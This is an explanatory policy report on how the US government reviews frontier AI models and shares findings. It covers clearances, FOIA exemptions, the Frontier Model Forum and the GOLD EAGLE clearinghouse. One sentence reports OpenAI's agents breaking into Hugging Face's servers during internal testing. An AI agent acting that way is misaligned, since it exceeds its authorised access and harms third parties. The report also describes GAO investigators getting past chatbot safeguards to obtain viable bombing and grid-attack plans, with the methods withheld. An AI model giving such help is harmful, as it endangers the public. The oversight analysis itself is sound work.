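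The data also have errors. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, noticed that the council changed one quarter's government-wide figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision. GAO, Congress's auditor, cites a 2023 inspector general's review which found that several of the seven intelligence organisations it covered did not accurately record or report how long clearances took. These errors don't cast doubt on a wait of several months, but a developer should not plan a release around the exact number.

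The wait may also get longer. DCSA had 98,000 investigations pending in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June. Refusals are a much smaller problem. The head of the Defense Department's hearings office says about 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

### Why this is hard for AI companies

Only US citizens can ordinarily hold a clearance. An agency can give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access, but not to Top Secret information. The citizenship rule excludes many people who build frontier models, because American developers recruit from around the world.

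The export controls of June 2026 showed how much developers depend on foreign staff. Anthropic had to cut off its foreign employees' access to two of its models until the government lifted the controls, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article adds that National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 lets agencies help companies vet their personnel. That help could reassure officials about a foreign researcher, but it would not make the researcher eligible for a clearance.

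Developers can hire people who already have clearances. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic doing this. If the company has a facility clearance, a recruit with a current clearance could start receiving classified information much sooner than a newly nominated engineer. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes up to two days to accept a vetted worker who moves within the Defense Department at the same or a lower level. But former intelligence officers usually join a company to protect it from spies, and they may not know how to retrain a model.

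Giving the engineers security clearances would solve only part of the problem, because they have to put the repair into an ordinary commercial product. If a filter lists the distinctive features of a secret attack tool, the list is classified too, and the company cannot run the filter on its normal servers. The engineers also have to explain their changes to the colleagues who review their code, most of whom will not have clearances. The company therefore needs a version of the finding it can use outside the secure room.

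### One cleared officer and an uncleared team

Suppose the government's testers in the invented cyber test know of an attack tool that a foreign intelligence service uses. They find that the model can rebuild the tool and use it against one make of switching-station controller. An official classifies the tool and the make of controller as Secret. The developer's head of security, the only cleared person available, learns of the finding in an agency's secure room ten days before the planned release. None of the people who train the model has a clearance.

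An employee briefed on a classified result may not tell uncleared colleagues which tool or controller the testers used, drop hints, or confirm a correct guess. Paraphrasing the facts does not make them unclassified. Even the existence of the finding might be secret, so before leaving the briefing she should ask the agency which sentences she may repeat.

She can still ask the company to take precautions that reveal nothing. If she has the authority, she can postpone the release, restrict the model to a few trusted customers or limit who may use the version without safeguards. She does not have to give the training team a reason. But her chief executive will probably want a reason before losing weeks of sales, and may not have a clearance.

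She can also ask the team to test the model against every common make of industrial controller and block any attacks that work. She should agree on the wording of the request with the agency first, because a sudden interest in a narrow subject could reveal the secret. If the team finds the weakness in its own tests, it can act on it, but she cannot tell the team that this was the weakness that worried the agency.

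A vague request wastes time. Suppose there are nine common makes and the team needs two days to test each. The team would finish in two days if it knew the right make, but without the name it can test only five before the release, which gives it a 56% chance of including the right one. The team might also block a lot of harmless advice to engineers who maintain power stations.

After the team repairs the model, the agency could test it and tell the team in one unclassified sentence whether the problem remains. NNSA did something similar when it checked the labels from Anthropic's classifier. The team would then know when to stop, but it would have as little guidance as before if the problem remained.

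### Writing for people without clearances

The easiest way to avoid this situation is to write the developer's version first. On the day the testers see the weakness, they could write: "Over several conversations, the model will help a user take control of industrial equipment. Treat linked requests as one request." Someone with authority over classification would need to check only that version before it went to the developer. The testers could then put the foreign tool and the make of controller in a separate report for cleared readers.

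This works well for safeguard weaknesses, but badly if the dangerous ability is itself the secret or if the developer needs a classified test question to reproduce the result.

A tearline is a version of a finished classified report for people with a lower clearance or none, so named because a reader could tear off the page below a line and pass it on. Intelligence agencies have used tearlines for years, but they write them late in the process, and every agency that contributed intelligence to the report may have to approve the wording. Each deletion also makes the warning less convincing. A developer that reads "the model may pose an elevated risk to industrial systems" will struggle to know what to do next.

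The government has had similar trouble with warnings about cyberattacks. In the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, Congress found that excessive classification interferes with timely sharing and causes confusion about who may receive what, including in the private sector. In 2013 President Obama's Executive Order 13636 called for prompt unclassified reports about threats to particular targets and faster clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies. But in 2026 MITRE still listed disjointed sharing of threat intelligence among the defence industry's problems, and recommended a repeatable way to deliver intelligence that companies can use. These sources do not measure how many days of delay over-classification causes, but they suggest that an instruction to share promptly is unlikely to be enough for AI findings.

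### Briefings, clearance programmes and liaison officers

In an emergency, an agency head can authorise disclosure to somebody who would normally be ineligible, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Agencies can also arrange temporary clearances for a single briefing, often called one-time read-ins. Reuters reported in 2013 that the FBI had done this for scores of bank executives and security officers. They joined a classified video conference from FBI field offices and learned who was behind attacks that had been disrupting banks' websites for most of a year.

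A read-in suits a decision that one person can make. In an hour, an agency could explain to a developer's chief executive why the company should postpone a release. But the chief executive would be bound to the same secrecy as the head of security, so the briefing would not help the engineers fix the problem.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a programme that gives clearances to state and local officials and to private-sector staff, including those who protect critical infrastructure. The industrial security rule has separate provisions for a DHS programme that shares classified information with critical infrastructure companies (eCFR). An AI developer might qualify for one of these programmes, but neither is quick. At a July 2026 meeting, a DHS official described a Texas police officer on a child exploitation task force who had waited eight months for a clearance (ISOO, *State,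 Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes*, 2026). DHS put off work on the clearance process to a later phase because it was so complex.

The same programme does show how cleared liaison officers can help. DHS places intelligence officers in fusion centres, the offices where federal, state and local authorities pool information about threats. About 87 of these centres have rooms approved for Secret information. A liaison officer posted to an AI company could read the classified report, learn what the engineers need, and ask the agency to release only that information. An officer who understood neither machine learning nor the classification rules would only add another step between the agency and the engineers.

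A developer can shorten the wait for secure facilities by sharing someone else's. A pilot programme called Classified Infrastructure as a Service lets small defence contractors and universities work on a provider's approved systems. MITRE wants the government to make shared classified space the normal arrangement. It also recommends wider use of a Defense Department programme that could give a few technical experts access to classified solicitations before anyone sponsors their company. Extending that programme to evaluation results would be sensible, though MITRE does not propose it.

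The industrial security rule also lets an agency request a limited facility clearance for a single, narrowly defined agreement or circumstance. The agency must describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk. This could be a partial solution for a developer that needs to see one agency's test results and has no other classified business.

The most practical arrangement is probably to prepare a few people before any test begins: someone who can delay a release, a security officer and at least two engineers who know the safeguards well. Two engineers can check each other's reasoning, and one can cover when the other is away. They could tell the testers which details matter for a repair, making the unclassified version more useful to everyone else. Relying on them alone would still be a mistake, because most of the work takes place outside the secure room.

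### Do outside testers lack clearances?

In November 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill to require government reviews, argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but cannot replace those reviews. According to MeriTalk, he said these organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

Some organisations outside the government already have the secure facilities for classified reviews, including the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as assessors. These are centres at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the Institute for Defense Analyses, among others, and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center. They could handle a classified benchmark much sooner than a company that first needed sponsorship for clearances.

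Gottheimer may have meant private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, for which his claim is harder to check. The industrial security rule forbids a company from using its facility clearance in advertising, so an evaluator not mentioning a clearance is weak evidence that it has none. Some of an evaluator's employees may also have clearances from earlier jobs, but they could not use them for the evaluator's work unless the evaluator had a facility clearance.

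A private evaluator without clearances could not run the NSA's classified benchmark or compare a model's behaviour with secret intelligence. It could still find a safeguard weakness with its own questions, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, and its staff could discuss the details with the developer's engineers as far as their contract allowed. Agencies could sponsor good evaluators for clearances, so not having them is a better reason to start the paperwork early than to exclude evaluators from classified reviews permanently.

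## What happens to a company's confidential results once an agency holds them?

Much of what a developer gives an agency is unclassified, so the clearance rules do not protect it. Once a copy is on a government server, a journalist can request it, another agency can ask for it and a congressional committee can demand it. The developer's contract with the agency covers part of this risk. For the rest, the developer relies on general secrecy laws. Congress wrote several of these to protect business secrets, and they are less suited to protecting dangerous information.

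### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose company secrets they learn on the job, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The Act covers trade secrets in the strict sense and confidential information about a company's processes and operations. An official who breaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed.

In the invented cyber test, a CAISI tester who told a friend at a rival company how the developer's safeguards work would probably be committing this crime. Leaking the safeguard weakness that the testers found themselves might also be a crime, because the act covers what officials learn by examining something.

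Prosecutors rarely bring cases under the Trade Secrets Act, and the company cannot sue under it, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The company can ask a court to block a release that an agency has announced, but that does not help against a leak. The act also does not cover most employees of government contractors, who are bound only by their contracts. It applies to a person "being" an officer or employee, so it is unclear whether it covers a tester who has since left for a rival developer. Prosecutors could charge that tester with stealing trade secrets, but they would have to prove that the tester intended to benefit someone other than the owner.

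The act has no specific rule on transfers between agencies. If CAISI wanted to send the developer's secrets to the National Security Agency, its lawyers would look for a law or regulation authorising the transfer, and would often find one. The developer's contract may well be stricter. NIST's template, for example, requires the company's written consent.

### Exemption 4 and its main gap

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to records that an agency holds, including those a company wrote. The agency decides whether one of the nine exemptions applies. A requester who disagrees can sue, and the judge decides the question afresh. Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before withholding it, unless the law forbids the release. It must still release any non-exempt part that it can reasonably separate from the rest.

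Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is confidential and "obtained from a person". For decades most courts treated information as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Six of the nine justices held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether the assurance is required. The other three justices, in an opinion by Justice Breyer, would also have required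 genuine harm to the owner's business.

The ruling makes the exemption much easier for a developer to claim, because it no longer has to prove that a rival would profit from reading about its safeguards. The developer still has to keep the information private, so it can't claim the exemption for anything in its system card. It would also be wise to get CAISI's promise of confidentiality in writing. A 1987 executive order also requires agencies to notify a company before releasing such material and to consider its objections.

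FOIA's exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", which includes a company but not the federal government. CAISI's testers produced the score of nine out of twelve, so the exemption may not cover it unless it reveals something the developer supplied. CAISI might then have to give the score to anyone who filed a FOIA request, and that release would be authorised by law. A tester who leaked the same score could still face prosecution. If the testing agreement qualifies as a CRADA, the CRADA statute's five-year protection could cover the score.

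FOIA has no general exemption for information that is unclassified but dangerous. Agencies used to stretch exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, to cover such information. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about the Navy's data on explosives stored at a base. An official who wants to keep CAISI's own elicitation method from the public may therefore be tempted to classify it, which would also keep it from the developer's uncleared engineers.

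### Exemptions 1, 3 and 5

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records, so it doesn't protect a dangerous finding that nobody has classified. A judge can reject a classification that breaks the rules but usually defers to officials about what would harm national security.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or specifically allows agencies to withhold. The Atomic Energy Act does this for Restricted Data. A statute passed since late October 2009 qualifies only if it expressly cites exemption 3. The Justice Department keeps a list of the statutes that courts have accepted and notes that courts have occasionally disagreed about whether a statute qualifies. A developer can rely on exemption 3 only if such a statute covers its kind of information, and no statute protects AI evaluation results as such.

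Exemption 5 covers memos within and between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. These include advice that officials exchange before a decision, lawyers' advice and confidential communications with the president. In the invented test, CAISI's draft advice to postpone the release would qualify. The exemption does not normally protect messages to a company that is pursuing its own interests, so the developer could not rely on it to keep a dispute with CAISI over the report's wording confidential.

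For the file on the invented cyber test, the likely claims would be these:

| Part of CAISI's file | Best ground for refusing a FOIA request | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own results and its description of the safeguards | Exemption 4 | Fails for anything the developer has published |
| The score | The CRADA statute | May not apply to a memorandum |
| The transcripts | Exemption 4, for the model's raw reasoning | The government's testers produced them |
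| The exploit | Exemption 1 | Applies only if an official classifies it |
| The draft advice on release | Exemption 5 | Weakens if the agency adopts the advice as its final position |

### Controlled unclassified information

An official marks a document as controlled unclassified information after matching its contents to a category in the National Archives' public registry. The categories include proprietary business information and weaknesses in information systems, so CAISI would probably mark the pages on the unpatched flaw. Anyone who handles those pages must then follow rules for storing, transmitting and destroying them.

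These rules are designed to let agencies share information. Officials may generally share a marked document with anyone whose access furthers a "lawful government purpose", as long as no law or approved limit on distribution forbids it. The National Security Agency would easily pass that test. The marking protects the developer better against a careless email than against a deliberate transfer it dislikes. An official who mishandles the document faces discipline at work, but the rules themselves carry no criminal penalty.

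If someone requests marked pages under FOIA, the agency must still release them unless an exemption applies. The rules do not cover records that a developer created for itself and keeps on its own systems, so CAISI's marking on its copy of the company's test results does not restrict what the company does with the original.

### What Congress can demand

An agency cannot use a FOIA exemption to withhold information from Congress. The executive branch interprets this rule as covering only the two chambers and their committees, so a member who requests CAISI's file alone has little more right to it than a journalist. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the administration may still resist by claiming executive privilege. Most such disputes end in negotiation.

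A developer has little control over results that reach a congressional committee. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they reveal in legislative proceedings, so a senator could read a company's secret into the record. Committees often agree to keep documents confidential or read them in a closed room, but the developer is usually not a party to the agreement.

Members of Congress may also be unable to tell voters what they know. The Justice Department's *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence relied on exemptions 1 and 3 to withhold parts of a letter written by two senators. If a senator learned from a classified briefing that the review of AI models had missed a danger, the public might never see the senator's complaint.

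### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Until June 2026, CAISI published assessments of models, so people could learn about its findings without a FOIA request. Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing them while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements with developers.

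Some officials saw the order to stop as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and some were upset because they thought a new group would repeat CAISI's work. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

If the halt was meant to last only until the agencies finished their framework, it should have ended around 1 August, but the centre had not resumed publication by November. Anyone who wants one of its unpublished scores now has to request it, so it matters in practice whether exemption 4 covers a score that the government produced.

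### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Nobody has yet tested in court whether these exemptions cover an evaluation result. In the closest case, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as a drift towards authoritarian government in the United States, is trying to obtain the text of the framework for the review.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's full text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. It asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

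The group asked the agencies to put its requests ahead of others, and they had ten days to decide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) describes their responses. The National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of its limited resources. The science office told the group to deliver the request by other means, which restarted the time limit. Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not acknowledge the requests in time.

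The claim of limited resources is believable. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests, and the office had proposed its first FOIA regulations only in March.

On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to order them to finish searching by 15 September and to either release the records or justify withholding them by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group does not want the classified benchmarks and thresholds, but argues that the rest is urgent because every new model goes through the review under rules that nobody outside can examine.

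By 15 September the science office had released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its requests. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November that the two sides had also reached an agreement in September, but that the administration had still refused to produce the key documents.

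The National Cyber Director's office sent the refusal in a letter of 30 October on behalf of all four defendants, along with a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, were withheld in full.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
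| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The use of exemption 1 for the framework is surprising because a White House official had implied to Axios in August that it was unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, or an official may have classified the document after Protect Democracy requested it. Executive Order 13526 allows classification after a request only record by record and under the direction of a senior official. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, the company representatives who read it that day should have held clearances. The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security, which matches neither the "serious damage" required for Secret nor the "exceptionally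 grave damage" required for Top Secret.

The government bases its exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects certain threat information that companies share with the government. A set of procedures written by officials does not obviously qualify, though it might include such information.

Exemption 5 may be the government's best argument. Advice given before a decision loses much of its protection once it becomes policy, which makes a finished framework harder to withhold. But the government also invokes the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that courts have treated this privilege as harder to overcome than the others. Still, in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013),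 a district judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely inside the government. Officials showed the AI framework to people outside the government, so Protect Democracy has at least as good an argument as the plaintiff in that case that the framework was not a confidential communication with the president.

The claim for the draft order is more conventional, since exemption 5 usually protects drafts and lawyers' comments. But the draft is an odd answer to Protect Democracy's question. The government offers this draft, dated nine days before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

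The government says the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. A customer list is a good example of what exemption 4 protects after *Argus Leader*. But the government itself decided which customers to clear, so it did not obtain those decisions from a company. A judge would have to consider whether they can be released without revealing the customers.

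Even the list of withheld records discloses that by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were already telling AI companies which partners they had cleared. They were still doing so in mid-September.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, so the exemptions are still only the government's claims. If Protect Democracy contests them, the judge can ask for sworn explanations or read the 60 pages in private. The refusal came 12 weeks after the requests, which is quick for FOIA. In the aircraft case, the Justice Department had estimated 620 days. But 12 weeks is still much longer than a frontier model typically stays in the lead.

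### The dispute over secrecy

Critics of the secrecy worry that it could hide favouritism and mistakes. In its complaint, Protect Democracy argues that a company left out of the trusted partners cannot find out why, and that the public cannot tell whether undue influence decided who got in. The group has not shown that any decision was corrupt, which would be difficult without the records. Its point about mistakes is easier to illustrate. In July, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside evaluators who study such behaviour do not know whether the government's review tests for it, so they cannot point out the omission if it doesn't.

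On 9 September more than two dozen organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that they ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen on the left. The signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. They also argue that Congress cannot sensibly write its own rules for frontier models without seeing the ones already in use.

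The White House says parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*. Defenders of secrecy also fear that disclosure could guide attackers, which is a good reason to withhold test tasks, transcripts and exploits.

But the critics are mostly asking for something else. Protect Democracy excluded the benchmarks from its requests, and the coalition accepts that the government may have to withhold some parts. Neither side's main argument conflicts with publishing the review's procedures.

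Publishing the names of the trusted partners is harder to justify, because a thief who wanted a model that is very good at hacking would learn which organisations had early access to it. The government could instead publish the criteria for choosing partners, as the Federation of American Scientists wants, and the number of partners in each industry. An excluded company could then check whether it met the criteria, although it would still have to take the government's word that its competitors did.

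### Publishing findings without methods

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has shown one way to publish the findings of a dangerous test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November.

In the spring, GAO's investigators had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid (MeriTalk, 2026). Each platform's safeguards blocked them at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but they got around the safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform within 12 hours. After consulting experts and doing their own research, the investigators judged the resulting plans largely viable, though some contained errors such as inaccurate maps.

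GAO published the scenarios, the time limit and its overall judgement. It withheld the prompts and the methods of bypassing the safeguards, and did not reveal which platform had produced each plan. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO withheld details because they could help others repeat the tests.

Congress learned enough from the work to act. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it, is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks.

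Without the prompts, however, readers can't judge how much the platforms contributed. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's answers from what the investigators added. Anthropic questioned whether the platforms offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO conceded that a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the report's scope. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to draw statistical conclusions or rank the platforms. Withholding the platforms' names was also sensible because readers would probably have treated the results as a ranking anyway.

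The companies could learn more than the public did. GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. GAO did not independently verify this.

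GAO had an easier task than CAISI would. It used products already on sale and did not need the developers' permission, so it had no testing contract to honour and little confidential company information to remove. CAISI depends on developers to give it access to their unreleased models. If its agreements allow, CAISI could still publish a score and a short judgement about severity while sending the transcripts only to the developer.

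GAO's approach was also slow. The public learned of the weaknesses about half a year after the investigators found them, and by then Google could reply that the tests had involved earlier models.

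## How can a warning reach other developers and infrastructure operators?

A weakness in one model's safeguards may also exist in rival models, and the software flaw in the hypothetical cyber test threatens hospitals and power companies that don't know about the test. Developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Warnings about software flaws usually go to the software's maker. Since July 2026, they can also go through GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse.

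### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that AI companies support. In June 2026 its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A later version of its home page names only the first four, so Meta and Amazon may have left. Neither list includes xAI, although CAISI has an agreement to test xAI's models.

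Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can report ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attempts by outsiders to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons or hacking. The developer in the invented test could therefore use the agreement to warn its rivals about the safeguard weakness, and could probably share the score as well. But the agreement would not help the developer reach the maker of the remote-access program, which is not a member.

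The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and better safety procedures. It says this helped members improve their models' security, but this is the Forum's assessment of its own programme.

The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how it is enforced, if at all, as a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a member may pass a rival's warning to CAISI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says members' lawyers helped define the scope of sharing between firms, and those lawyers may well have wanted limits on passing information further. A member that receives a warning could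 still test its own model for the same weakness and, unless the agreement forbids it, report that result to CAISI.

### From the testers to a hospital

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker writes a fix, customers install it, and the details become public later. If many products share the flaw or the maker does not respond, a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its online platform, VINCE, lets finders, software makers and officials discuss a flaw confidentially. The centre normally publishes details of a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if there is no fix, because makers might otherwise delay indefinitely.

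The hospital's IT staff need only a sentence such as "Install tonight's update, or switch off remote access until you can," not the exploit or the transcripts. It reveals that the program has a serious flaw but little about how to exploit it. Many industries have a sharing centre that passes on such messages. For example, WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) told water utilities about the new clearinghouse two days after its launch. The hospital still has to decide how urgent the update is. Luta Security, a company that advises on handling software flaws, argues that no central body can set one order for installing updates that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

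If government testers found the flaw, the maker might not hear about it. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a policy the White House published in 2017, agencies decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it for intelligence and law enforcement. According to the policy, agreements with outside partners may also restrict disclosure. A developer that wants the maker warned should therefore say so in its testing contract.

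### What is GOLD EAGLE?

GOLD EAGLE is the clearinghouse that section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury Secretary to set up within 30 days. It covers software flaws, while the section 3 review covers how dangerous a model is. According to the Federal Register text, it is meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate the fixes. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

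The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse's launch on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, without naming any participating company. The Treasury houses it, and CISA and the Defense Department help run it. Reports come in through VINCE, where software sorts them before they go to the CERT Coordination Center. CISA still wants people to use VINCE as usual for flaws found without AI, and existing incident channels for active attacks, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

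In the invented test, the developer could report the flaw to GOLD EAGLE, which would check whether anyone else had already found it. Engineers from industry and government could then help the software maker fix it, and the clearinghouse could warn electricity companies first. It is unclear how well these warnings would work. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported at the launch that officials were still building a way to share information about flaws without leaking it. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the announcement did not say how long findings would stay among participants, or whether a software maker could tell customers outside the programme. A hospital outside the programme might therefore hear about the flaw later than a large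 bank that has joined.

A senior official told The Record that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes GOLD EAGLE possible, and that without the Act's renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Act was due to expire on 30 September when Protect Democracy cited this remark in its complaint. Protect Democracy adds that the Act protects companies that share information but gives nobody authority to run a clearinghouse. If the Act lapsed, GOLD EAGLE could stay open, but company lawyers might advise against sending it information.

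Security experts disagree on whether GOLD EAGLE is worth having. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor says the private sector already does this job well. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, sees value in a body that checks reports and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she says the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

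Such a wait would make GOLD EAGLE useless for the most urgent flaws. In March the security company Mandiant reported that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. The developer in the invented test should therefore tell the program's maker directly on the day it finds the flaw, and use GOLD EAGLE to reach the operators.

A database of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for foreign spies and criminals. Moussouris asks why they would attack a thousand software projects separately if they could find the flaws in one place. The Treasury's financial crimes unit recently took some systems offline after an intruder got in, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The breach has no reported link to GOLD EAGLE, but it might still make a company hesitate to report an unfixed flaw.

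### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with government. Indicators include information necessary to describe or identify a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an attack caused. A defensive measure, such as a rule that blocks a known attack, detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Companies may share only for a cybersecurity purpose and must first remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat.

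A company that follows the rules cannot be sued for sharing. If it shares electronically with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process to get this protection. An email to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, might therefore not qualify. Some reports to GOLD EAGLE might not qualify either, because the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and a university runs its intake. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether the Act fully covers what they do there, and suggests that GOLD EAGLE's contract terms could fill some gaps.

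The antitrust protection lets rival companies exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other deal with threats. Shared information is also exempt from disclosure under FOIA and state public-records laws. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) adds that sharing does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, and that the Act limits what agencies may do with the information. For example, they may not use it to punish a company's lawful conduct, though regulators may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules.

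These protections cover the act of sharing, but a company can still be sued for having poor security. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending information about its flaws to GOLD EAGLE.

The Act also leaves existing contracts in force, so an outside evaluator bound by a broad nondisclosure agreement still needs the developer's permission to warn the program's maker.

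### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress passed the Act in December 2015 with an expiry date of 30 September 2025. The Act lapsed when the government shut down the next day, and Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days, until Trump signed an extension through September 2026 on 3 February. The extension is retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), and changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

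Congress extended the Act again in September 2026. As of November, it is due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The House has passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Thirty-five business associations, whose members include banks and utilities, want the final bill to keep this extension. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) reports that the House and Senate are now negotiating the bill.

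Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a long renewal, because he wants it to address his free speech concerns. Hassan is due to take over the Senate's homeland security committee from Paul in January, which may make one easier, but only after the December deadline.

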